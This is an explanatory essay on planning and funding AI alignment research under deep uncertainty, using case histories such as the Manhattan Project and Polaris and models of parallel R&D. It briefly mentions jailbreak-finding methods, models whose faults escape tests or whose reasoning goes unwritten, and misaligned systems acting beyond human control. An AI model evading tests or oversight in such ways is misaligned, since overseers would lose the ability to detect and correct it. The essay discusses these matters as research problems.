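# Managing alignment research programmes under extreme technological uncertainty

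## Why is alignment research hard to plan?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and governments all do it or fund it. As in any research, managers have to choose questions, set deadlines, and divide people and money among competing ideas, but here they know unusually little. No one can say which approaches will work, researchers have no agreed test of success, and the time left depends on how fast AI improves.

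A research agenda is a set of linked research questions that a team pursues on a stated view of how the answers would help. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has an agenda focused on AI systems that act on their own, outside human control, and could do egregious harm. According to UK AISI, no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The team works backwards from a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. It takes a promising approach, sketches the safety case the approach would support if it worked, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. Where possible, it restates each unjustified step as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and looks for researchers with the right expertise.

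A portfolio is all the projects that one funder or organisation supports, judged together. UK AISI backs the Alignment Project, which it describes as a global fund of over £27 million. Other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund's list of priority questions is ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and UK AISI warns that some topics get more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them.

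A milestone is a result due by a set date that informs a decision about a project. Most alignment goals lack a ready measure of whether a milestone has been met. Anthropic, an AI company, had such a measure for a goal in a neighbouring area, the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had "moderate confidence" of success, and it finished on October 6, nearly three months early.

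### Four kinds of uncertainty

Ordinary project planning assumes that the planner knows enough to list the tasks, estimate how long each will take and add some slack. Arnoud De Meyer, Christoph Loch and Michael Pich, then at the business school INSEAD, studied 16 projects and argued in *Managing Project Uncertainty* (2002) that this approach suits only the mildest of four kinds of uncertainty.

The mildest kind of uncertainty is variation, where many small influences shift costs and dates within a known range. A shipyard building a cruise ship may have 2,000 people from 500 subcontractors on site at once, but it knows how to build the ship. Its manager plans with buffers, watches for slippage and chases late work.

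Foreseen uncertainty covers events that planners can identify in advance but can't be sure will happen. The Ladera Ranch team, which moved millions of cubic yards of earth for a housing development in California, knew that the soil might be wet or dry and of several types, and that each kind would have to be dug differently. A manager facing this kind of uncertainty lists the risks, prepares a response to each, and watches for signs that it is needed.

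Sometimes the same team came across prehistoric ruins, or a rare plant or animal. These are examples of unforeseen uncertainty, which the three researchers later called unforeseeable. Planners cannot name such factors in advance, so no contingency plan covers them. Managers have to watch for surprises, solve new problems as they arise, and keep partners willing to accept a changed plan.

In chaos, even the project's goal and basic assumptions are unstable, and the team may end up making something quite different from what it intended. The manager acts more like an entrepreneur, trying things quickly, redefining the project based on the results and staying ready to stop it.

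Managers can harm a project by preparing only for the risks they can name. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, describe Circored, a plant for turning iron ore into briquettes with a process that its developers had tried only at laboratory scale. The team drew up detailed risk lists with preventive and contingent actions. Start-up began well in February 1999, but then one problem followed another for more than a year. Most of these problems were not on the lists, and few of the listed ones occurred. The project manager lost credibility by repeatedly telling the board that the latest fix would work, and the owners replaced the leadership in spring 2000. The plant began operating successfully in March 2001, partly because the first team had already found the worst faults.

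The scheme rests on a small base, since its authors derived it from 16 cases they had chosen rather than testing it on new ones. By 2006 they had cut the list to three kinds, no longer listing chaos separately, and treated complexity (how strongly the influences on a project interact) as a second dimension. Unforeseeable uncertainty and chaos probably differ only in degree.

### Payoffs, actions and states of the world

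*On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) models the same idea mathematically. A project's payoff depends on the team's actions and on the state of the world, meaning every factor that might influence the result, from technical difficulty to competitors' intentions. Actions also change the state of the world. A team that knew the starting state and the true chain of causes could, in principle, work out the payoff of every possible set of actions and pick the best.

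Real teams have something coarser. They sort the possible states into events they can tell apart, such as "wet soil" and "dry soil", give each a probability, and rely on an approximate picture of cause and effect. Pich and colleagues state two conditions under which this is good enough:

- Any two states that the team lumps together must give the same payoff whatever the team does. A finer list would then change no decision.
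- What really happens after an action must lie within what the team's causal picture allows for.

If both hold, the team can write a policy, a rule that sets in advance which action to take after each signal. The value of watching for signals is the amount by which the best policy outperforms the best fixed plan. Pich and colleagues call this approach instructionism, and it includes schedules, risk lists and decision trees.

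Now suppose there are ruins under some of the wet soil. The team's list has wet soil as a single event, but the payoffs are very different with and without ruins. The first condition has failed, and the team doesn't know it. The team cannot work out an average or a spread for outcomes it has never thought of, so even a generous contingency budget is a guess.

Pich and colleagues describe two strategies, learning and selectionism. In learning, the team notices signals that contradict its picture of the project, revises that picture and plans again. *Managing the unknown* (Loch, De Meyer and Pich, 2006) calls this trial-and-error learning. In selectionism, the team pursues several solutions, compares the results and keeps the best. Roughly, selectionism looks better when learning is slow or costly and the need is urgent, while one adaptable line of work looks better when each extra attempt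 is expensive and there is time.

That "roughly" reflects the authors' own view that precise rules for choosing were unknown and that the theory still needed empirical tests. Their argument that the list of strategies is complete rests on an analogy with biology, where organisms also cope through fixed instructions, learning or large numbers of varied offspring. The analogy is suggestive, though a species can survive losing nearly all its offspring and a research funder usually can't afford comparable losses.

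### How large projects turn out

De Meyer and colleagues rely on Roger Miller and Donald Lessard's study of 60 large engineering projects for evidence of how often surprises of this sort wreck a project. Miller and Lessard (2007), in *Evolving Strategy*, list 15 hydroelectric dams, 17 thermal and nuclear power plants, 6 urban transport facilities, 10 other pieces of civil infrastructure, 4 oil platforms and 8 technology initiatives. The researchers generally interviewed seven or eight people for each project, including sponsors, bankers, contractors and regulators. The results appear in an extract from their book, printed with an interview with Miller in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *PROJECT MANAGEMENT* (2001).

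| Result | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Met cost targets | 81.9% |
| Met schedule targets | 71.9% |
| Met most stated objectives | 45.0% |
| Below target but satisfactory, without crises | 18.3% |
| Restructured after crises | 16.6% |
| Abandoned after high development spending | 6.6% |
| Taken over by a public authority after the sponsor's bankruptcy | 10.0% |
| Abandoned as a white elephant | 3.3% |

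Each project falls into exactly one of the last six rows. About four projects in five kept to budget, but fewer than half achieved most of what their sponsors wanted. The bottom four rows contain 22 of the 60 projects. De Meyer and colleagues round these figures and report that 20% "were abandoned", but half of those projects had passed to a public authority.

Miller told the magazine that failure was most often associated with unpredictable turbulence. One of his examples is a dam whose data put the river's maximum flow at 60,000 cubic metres per second, when the true figure was closer to 80,000. He also said that the engineering usually performed well, and that projects deteriorated because of politics, contract disputes and questions about integrity. The study is therefore good evidence that surprises cause big projects to fail, but rather weak evidence about technical surprises, which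 matter more in alignment. It also offers no simple remedy, since Miller and Hobbs (2000), in *A framework for managing large complex projects*, analysed the same 60 projects and found that individual management practices showed little relation to performance.

### Four features of alignment research

Alignment projects have plenty of ordinary variation: experiments overrun and people leave. Four other features cause the deeper trouble.

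The goal of alignment is partly undefined. "Act as people intend" does not specify which people, or what they would intend in situations they have never considered. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the UK AISI team's agenda, Pfau says that researchers lack adequate objectives for supervising some of the tasks they want AI to do. A team may therefore discover halfway through that it has been solving the wrong problem, which is chaos in the 2002 sense.

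Success is hard to verify. An AI model that behaves well in tests may be safe, or it may have a fault that the tests cannot reach. Researchers look for such faults mainly by reading a model's outputs and its written reasoning, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that these will reveal less as models improve. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The difficulty of detecting faults creates unforeseeable uncertainty, because nobody can list faults they cannot detect. It also weakens both of the remedies that Pich and colleagues propose. Learning requires signals that contradict the team's picture, and selectionism requires a visible payoff to choose between approaches. A funder who backs five approaches benefits much less from doing so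 if they cannot tell which one worked.

Progress in AI capabilities sets the deadline for alignment research, and an alignment team cannot postpone the next generation of AI the way a dam's sponsor can postpone its opening. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at UK AISI, said in a UK government press release that alignment progress was not fast enough relative to AI development, and the institute describes the gap between capabilities and safeguards as growing fast. The arrival date of the next generation is mostly a foreseen uncertainty, because planners can name the event and prepare for early and late dates, even if they disagree widely about the odds. The new systems' capabilities are harder to list in advance, and that part is unforeseeable.

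Some failures are permanent. Irving worries that capable, misaligned systems could act beyond human control. This possibility makes unforeseeable uncertainty the central danger rather than a nuisance, because a team can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. The Circored engineers could cool the plant, fix the fault and heat it up again. Alignment researchers can also fix faults and try again with weaker systems, and much of their work consists of this. Whether the lessons carry over to stronger systems is an open question, and a team may learn the answer too late to use it.

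### What counts as evidence

Nobody has a long record of managing alignment research, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields, and its quality varies. Randomised trials give the best evidence that a practice improves results, because they assign the practice to projects at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Research funders seldom run such trials. The next best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside rule or accident separates projects that were otherwise alike. For example, when a grant competition funds everyone above a cut-off score, researchers can compare the applicants just above and just below it, who were nearly equal.

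Comparisons between projects are weaker evidence. In Miller and Lessard's sample, 19 of the 25 projects run by large network operators such as electric utilities succeeded, against about half of those run by ad hoc alliances. The operators may have managed their projects better, but they also had more money and steadier revenue, and the comparison cannot fully separate these explanations. Miller says that a statistical model built on the sample predicted performance in 87% of cases, but the researchers had already observed those cases, and predicting them is much easier than predicting new ones.

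Case histories are even weaker evidence of cause, though they are the best source on how people made a decision and what they knew at the time. Models such as that of Pich and colleagues fall outside this ranking because they show what follows from a set of assumptions, which somebody still has to check. The similarity between fields also matters. An excellent trial in drug development may carry over badly to a field that does not yet know the predictive validity of its own tests, meaning how closely their scores track the outcome that matters.

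Case histories also suffer from survivorship bias, because they cover only the projects that did well enough to be remembered. Suppose 90 research programmes have no contingency plans and 9 of them succeed, while 10 have contingency plans and 2 of them succeed. A historian who studies only the 11 successes will notice that 9 had no such plans and may conclude that planning for trouble gets in the way. But the programmes with plans succeeded twice as often, 20% against 10%. The historian would have to count the 89 failures as well to see this. Arguing only from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, has the same problem.

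Even careful researchers can judge a project a success too early. The 2002 article on the four kinds of uncertainty included IhrPreis.de, a German internet start-up founded in 1999, as a success story. The company began with auctions in which customers named their own price. When that market faltered, it moved into software for businesses and then a ticket search engine for travel agents. One investor complained that he had paid for a sausage factory and was getting fighter planes. By 2006, De Meyer and colleagues had to add that the travel business had shrunk and that the company had closed in 2002 and returned half of the invested money.

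## How did the atomic bomb and early missile projects handle unknowns?

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of selectionism, also called the use of parallel approaches. The project cost about $2.2 billion and had produced two types of working bomb by August 1945. Historians have documented its main decisions closely, including what its leaders did and didn't know when they made them.

An atomic bomb needs fissile material. When a neutron splits one of its atoms, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms in turn. By 1941 physicists had two candidates. One was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common uranium-238, so engineers would have to separate the two by weight, which differs by only about 1%. The other was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg had identified at Berkeley early that year. Making it in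 quantity would take a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, and nobody had yet got one to work.

### Backing several methods at once

In the spring of 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific leader of the atomic bomb project, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. Conant said all the methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily put six months or a year between them. He warned that anyone who dropped some of them at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses the letter to explain why the project's leaders refused to choose among the methods.

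On May 23 Conant's committee recommended taking four methods to pilot plants and production planning. One was the pile. The other three separated uranium:

- Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, which the lighter molecules cross more readily.
- The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
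- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards.

According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the committee backed all four because it could not identify a front-runner and had plenty of money.

Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the bomb project in September 1942. On October 5 he asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of fissile material each bomb would need. He expected a margin of error of 25 or 50 per cent. They told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, so a figure of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves later compared himself to a caterer preparing for between ten and a thousand guests. He could not size a factory on that basis, but after a long discussion he accepted that nobody could give him a better number.

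Groves responded by setting deadlines for decisions. On the same visit he gave the Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a pile design. He told the scientists that a wrong decision was better than none, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one. In November the project's leaders dropped their first method, the centrifuge, because Westinghouse's model kept breaking down from vibration. They sent the other three methods to full-scale plants, skipping the pilot stage.

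The project's leaders had little evidence that any of the three methods would work. Gaseous diffusion had not yet produced any uranium-235, and Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works on December 1, the day before Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. Expert rankings also changed quickly. That autumn the supervising scientists had considered backing only the electromagnetic method, until Conant talked them out of it. Within weeks a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce enough uranium to matter, though the project eventually needed both.

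President Roosevelt approved the full programme on December 28, 1942, on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The final bill was more than four times as large. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Site | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million |
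| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion, added in 1944 | $16 million |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | $390 million |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million |

Skipping the pilot stage led to breakdowns and delays. When Y-12 started up in the autumn of 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first production unit on December 15. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

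### The crisis of 1944

By then the gaseous diffusion plant was also in trouble because nobody could make a good enough barrier. A third problem came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bomb.

Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. The laboratory expected that a working plutonium gun would need only minor changes to work with uranium. But plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, and if they do so too often, the stray neutrons start a chain reaction before the two pieces have come together, and the bomb fizzles. Early measurements, on tiny samples from a particle accelerator, suggested that a fast enough gun would work. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, and the new samples split spontaneously at five times the earlier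 rate. Further measurements confirmed this, and by July the project's leaders had concluded the plutonium gun would never work. The gun design was still usable with uranium, but the project had far too little uranium, and it had no workable bomb design for the plutonium it was about to receive.

Oppenheimer's backup was implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. In this design, explosives around a plutonium core crush it inwards. The collapse has to be almost perfectly symmetrical, which nobody had ever achieved, and some scientists doubted that it was possible. In two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around the problem. On July 18 he told Groves that work on purifying plutonium for the gun should stop at once, but that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart it with a delay of no more than a month. He explained that he wanted this hedge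 because the measurements were new and the physicists might have misread them.

The backup group had given Los Alamos about a year's head start and some important findings, but nothing close to a finished weapon. The laboratory froze the implosion design only at the end of February 1945. So much doubt remained that Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium in a full test, which succeeded on July 16 with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6 was a gun-type uranium weapon, and the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later used implosion. Without implosion, the $390 million spent at Hanford would have produced plutonium that could not be used in a bomb.

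The failure of the plutonium gun was only partly unforeseeable, though Lenfle treats it as a case of unforeseeable uncertainty. The physicists had identified spontaneous fission as a risk early on, and Oppenheimer and Groves set up the backup largely because they distrusted a material they knew so little about. The physicists did not expect plutonium from a reactor to behave so differently from plutonium made in an accelerator, but the backup covered this problem because it had been set up for trouble with plutonium in general.

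### Combining the uranium plants

The uranium problem had a different solution, which began with thermal diffusion, a method the project had already rejected. Liquid uranium hexafluoride is placed between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules collect near the hot wall and rise. A government committee dismissed the method in 1940, and Bush and Conant passed over it again in 1942 because they thought it would take too long. Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines, without direct help from Groves.

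In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out to Groves that Abelson's thermal diffusion process could enrich uranium slightly for the other plants, even if it didn't produce bomb-grade uranium itself. Abelson's plant had 100 columns. Groves gave a contractor 90 days from September 27 to get one with 2,142 columns running at Oak Ridge. By April 1945 it was clear that the best arrangement was to run the plants in series, with uranium going from thermal diffusion (S-50) to gaseous diffusion (K-25) and then to electromagnetic separation (Y-12). S-50 cost about 3% as much as K-25. Thermal diffusion was available at short notice only because another funder had continued to support it for a different purpose.

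Lenfle's more general lesson is that managers can do more with parallel approaches than race them and pick a winner, which is how most earlier writers had described parallel work. The Manhattan Project's leaders also moved people between approaches, added an approach they had once discarded, and joined competing approaches into one process. Lenfle dates the change from racing to combining to the crisis of 1944. That is probably somewhat late, because the Department of Energy records that in the late summer of 1943 Groves had already cut back K-25 and planned to send its half-enriched output to Y-12. The main point still holds, as does Lenfle's condition that the approaches be compatible. The plants could work in series because they all took in uranium and turned out richer uranium. Even so, Y-12's first-stage units needed extensive redesign and retooling before they could process K-25's slightly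 enriched output. An alignment funder who hopes to combine approaches later would have to check whether one team's results are in a form that another can use, and how much work it would take to adapt them.

### Atlas, Titan and Polaris

The US Air Force hedged similarly on Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile. In the mid-1950s it hired second contractors for major parts such as the engines and the guidance system. In 1955 it also ordered a second missile, the two-stage Titan, from another company in case Atlas failed. Both missiles worked and entered service, so the Air Force had paid for a second weapon that Atlas's success made less necessary.

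The Navy designed its Polaris missile to be fired from a submarine under water and hit a target more than a thousand miles away. Many people thought this impossible at the time, according to Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*. The Navy originally wanted a range of 1,500 nautical miles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Navy decided that an early deployment date mattered more than the full range, and accepted a first version that could reach about 1,200. Submarines carried that version to sea in 1960, and the next version achieved the original range. Unlike Groves, the Navy responded to uncertainty by cutting the specification to protect the date, which made sense because a shorter-range missile was still useful.

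Polaris became famous for its planning system, PERT (program evaluation and review technique). PERT maps the events in a project as a network and estimates how long the project will take when the length of each step is uncertain. The Navy office in charge of Polaris developed it in 1957 and promoted it so well that nearly 1,000 books and articles about it had appeared by 1964.

Sapolsky asked people on the project which of them had used PERT data, and Laufer and Russell (2014) reprint the answers. None of the contractors' executives had used it, and many of them assumed that the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and pointed to the programme evaluators. The evaluators pointed to the Navy's representatives at the plants, who said it must have been someone else. These were recollections, but it is hard to believe that all four groups had forgotten a tool they relied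 on.

Sapolsky concluded that PERT mattered because outsiders believed in it. The charts and computers helped the Polaris office win money and priority, and kept auditors and budget officials from interfering, which left the engineers free to work. An outsider who sees a research programme with an impressive roadmap therefore learns rather little about how its managers make decisions. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, adds that project management researchers mostly ignored Sapolsky's finding for forty years.

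### How a different method got the credit

According to Lenfle and Loch (2010), the Manhattan Project and the early missile projects began with missions beyond what anyone could then do, and found solutions through parallel trials and trial-and-error learning. Their paper, *Lost Roots*, argues that textbooks are therefore wrong to trace modern project management to these projects, as they often do. The projects broke the basic rule of the phased method, which many firms call stage-gate. In that method, managers define the mission and the system at the start, then carry out the work in phases, with a formal decision between one phase and the next.

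Economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, studied weapons development in the 1950s and criticised attempts to specify a whole system in advance. In a 1958 paper, Burton Klein and William Meckling contrasted Mr Optimizer, who looks for the best design at the outset, with Mr Skeptic, whose approach they preferred. Mr Skeptic commits money in stages and keeps the programme flexible while there is still a lot to learn.

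Lenfle and Loch blame the change on events of the 1960s. Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961 and brought in much tighter central control. The Defense Department and NASA wrote phased planning into their rules, and academic writing followed. The Project Management Institute, a new professional body, then taught the method to a generation of managers. Lenfle and Loch say the profession ended up carrying out moderately novel projects for people who had already settled the mission. They also report, in a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, that experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the bomb project really worked.

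The argument is convincing about the Manhattan Project and less so about Polaris. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) found the two projects quite different. The leaders of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while those of the Manhattan Project explored several solutions at once. One of the two researchers behind the original argument therefore later helped to show that the famous early projects did not share a single method. Historical accident also doesn't fully explain the spread of the phased method, since *Moving Beyond Stage-Gate Project Management* (Loch and Si, 2023) accepts that it works well for incremental improvements and objects to its use for breakthroughs.

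### Would the same methods work elsewhere?

Almost no research manager has a budget like Groves's. Lenfle concedes that the project's resources were nearly unlimited, but says this doesn't weaken the findings, because the money let managers try many strategies that researchers could then observe. That is a fair defence of a study of what managers can do, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to fund a fourth approach at the expense of the first three. Groves rarely had to make that choice, since he valued time more than money. In a later chapter, *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) concede that the same methods might not reproduce some of these successes today. Huge projects then served national priorities, and managers had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

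The bomb project's technical questions also had unusually clear answers. Researchers needed only a few months of measurements on a new plutonium sample to rule out the plutonium gun, a design that had taken most of the laboratory's effort. The separation plants' output could be compared by its percentage of uranium-235, and the July test proved that implosion worked. Alignment researchers have few such measurements to help them decide when to switch to a backup.

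People study the Manhattan Project because it succeeded, so the survivorship bias described earlier applies. Lenfle chose it as a landmark breakthrough and the classic case in the literature. It can show how parallel work proceeds, but a single success can't show how much parallel work raises the odds. Judging that also requires studying failures, including one from the same country that drew on the same atomic science.

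### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US Air Force began studying whether a nuclear reactor could power a bomber, which could then stay in the air far longer than any plane that burned fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, later became a partner. The programme had plenty of money and tried more than one approach. General Electric worked on a design that passed air directly through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney worked on one that used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine.

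The government cancelled the programme in March 1961. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the total cost at $1,040 million, nearly half what the Manhattan Project cost, before adjusting for inflation. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but they had never flown a plane on nuclear power or even built a prototype. The Atomic Energy Commission said the work on shielding and high-temperature materials had been of great value to the space programme, but could not quantify that value.

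GAO's auditors found that the goal kept changing, from research to an urgent weapon and back. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the Defense Department for a decision it needed, then waited more than two years for it. Temporary review groups made brief visits and gave advice, and few members of one group served on the next. Facilities worth about $17 million stood idle or nearly idle because the plans that required them had changed. For three years, General Electric's monthly reports did not connect costs to particular experiments, so officials could not tell from them how much each line of work cost.

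GAO's auditors concluded that such a complex effort needed reasonably stable objectives. Aviation Week (1963) reported that constant reviews and changes of direction had doomed the programme, but GAO's evidence doesn't establish that. The auditors said they had not examined whether the changes were justified, and steadier management might only have produced a heavy, dangerous aircraft that nobody needed. The programme may also have stopped too soon. A timeline in *Giving Wings To The Atom* records that a 1948 expert study expected success to take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The government stopped 13 years after the study, having spent about half that amount.

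Still, parallel designs, money and a willingness to change plans were not enough on their own to explain the Manhattan Project's success, because the aircraft programme had two engine designs, a billion dollars and repeated changes of plan, and it never produced an aircraft. Groves changed his methods many times, but everyone on his project agreed on what they were trying to make, and he and a small committee could settle disputes in days. The purpose of the aircraft programme kept changing, and no one had the authority to settle it. Managers of alignment research can't be as certain of the end product as Groves was, since part of their goal is still undefined. But they can decide who has the authority to change the goal, and make sure that a decision to change it doesn't take two years.

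The aircraft programme also complicates Lenfle and Loch's account of the 1960s, because at least some of the control they regret was a response to flexible programmes that had gone badly. The Defense Department, by then run by McNamara, agreed with GAO that slow decisions and shifting goals had hurt the aircraft programme, and said it had introduced many new management procedures to limit such problems in future.

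## How many approaches should be pursued at once?

Groves had the money to back every method that looked promising. Most managers have to decide whether one more approach is worth its cost. Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, built a mathematical model to help the Air Force make that decision. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favoured parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when nobody knew which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

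Nelson's 1961 article on the subject includes an example about a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes back over. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Before the tests, every design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one, if it has one. On average, the plans turn out like this:

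| Prototypes | Cost | Time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

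The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later work, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%. Further prototypes cost more money than they save, but they also save time. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner, which makes three prototypes the best number.

Scherer added the last row, objecting that Nelson had compared only plans that build all the prototypes at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and start another only if the first is poor. That plan is the slowest and cheapest in the table. If a month's delay costs less than about $500,000, the one-at-a-time plan beats every parallel plan. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time, and its value depends on how much a month is worth. However, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic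 missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Scherer thinks Schriever had overheads in mind, which mount up for as long as a project lasts.

### When to stop adding approaches

In a simplified version of the problem, a manager backs n approaches, each with the same chance p of working, and needs only one to succeed. If the approaches are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

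An additional approach makes a difference only if all the others fail. If each approach has an independent probability p of succeeding, and success is worth V, the nth approach adds an expected value of V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The manager should keep adding approaches while that amount is more than the cost of one.

If each approach has a 10% chance of working and a success is worth 100 times the cost of one approach, the first approach adds ten times its cost in expected value. The tenth adds 3.9 times its cost, the twenty-second adds 1.09 times, and the twenty-third adds slightly less than it costs. The manager should therefore back 22 approaches, which gives about a 90% chance that at least one will work. A small error in the number does little harm, since backing only 15 reduces the expected net gain by about 5%.

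Getting the odds wrong matters much more. With the same costs and the same prize, the best number changes like this:

| Chance that each approach works | Approaches worth backing | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 98% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| 1% | None (the first only breaks even) | – |

The lower each approach's chance of success, the more approaches are worth funding, until the chance is so low that none are. If success is worth 100 times the cost of one project, a manager who can't tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance doesn't know whether to back 35 approaches or none. Nobody in alignment can estimate the odds that finely. But preventing a catastrophe may be worth far more than 100 times the cost of one project. If it is worth 10,000 times as much, the formula recommends about 460 approaches even when each has only a 1% chance. A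 funder would run out of good researchers and different ideas long before that. The shortage of different ideas is the worse problem, because the formula counts only approaches that fail independently.

### Approaches that fail together

The Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment plants used different physical processes, so a faulty barrier in one plant did not affect the magnets in another. Research projects on one topic often have more in common. For instance, several alignment teams might all assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and if that assumption is wrong, all their projects could fail.

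Suppose every approach depends on one such assumption, which has a 40% chance of being false, and all of them fail if it is. If each approach still has a 10% chance of working overall, it must have a one-in-six chance when the assumption holds, because 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. The probability that at least one of ten approaches succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁰), or about 50%, compared with 65% if the approaches were independent. Adding more approaches cannot raise it above 60%, the probability that the assumption holds.

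A manager who backed 22 of the projects, expecting a 90% chance that at least one would succeed, would really have a 59% chance. Looking at the projects one by one would not reveal the problem, because each still has the same 10% chance as before.

The best number of approaches falls from 22 to 13. A fourteenth approach of the same kind would add value worth 0.93 times its cost. An approach with the same 10% chance of success that didn't rely on the shared assumption would add about 4.6 times its cost. Even with a 2.5% chance, it would add slightly more than it cost. Funding a less promising idea can therefore be a better use of money if the idea would fail for different reasons.

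Scherer warns that this can easily happen inside a single organisation, which may launch many parallel trials but favour certain broad technical approaches. The 40% in the example is invented, and a real manager would have trouble estimating the true figure. A manager can more easily ask each team what would have to be true for its approach to work, and look for answers that several teams share. This misses assumptions that the teams don't realise they are making.

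### Trying one approach at a time

If there is time to try approaches in sequence, the manager also has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher he called Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the odds of what it contains. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found.

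Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, which is the value of the prize Pandora would already need to hold for the box to be only just worth opening. Suppose a box costs c to open and contains a prize worth V with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If she already holds a prize worth z, opening the box gains her V − z with probability p. The expected gain equals the cost when p × (V − z) = c, so the reservation value is V − c/p. Pandora should open the boxes in order of reservation value, starting with the highest, and stop when her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

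Consider two research projects:

| | Prize | Chance | Cost | Average net gain alone | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Project B | 300 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

The manager should start with Project B, even though A is worth more on its own and is five times as likely to succeed. If she starts with A, she will want to try B whatever happens, because even after A succeeds, B offers a one-in-ten chance of gaining another 200 for a cost of 10. She therefore always pays for both projects, and her average net gain is 45. If she starts with B, it succeeds one time in ten, and she then has no reason to pay for A. She saves A's cost of 20 in those cases, which raises her average net gain to 47.

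Weitzman concluded that unlikely projects with large payoffs "should be prime candidates for early investigation". The chance of a poor result isn't a reason to put off such a project, because the manager can still go back to a safer one.

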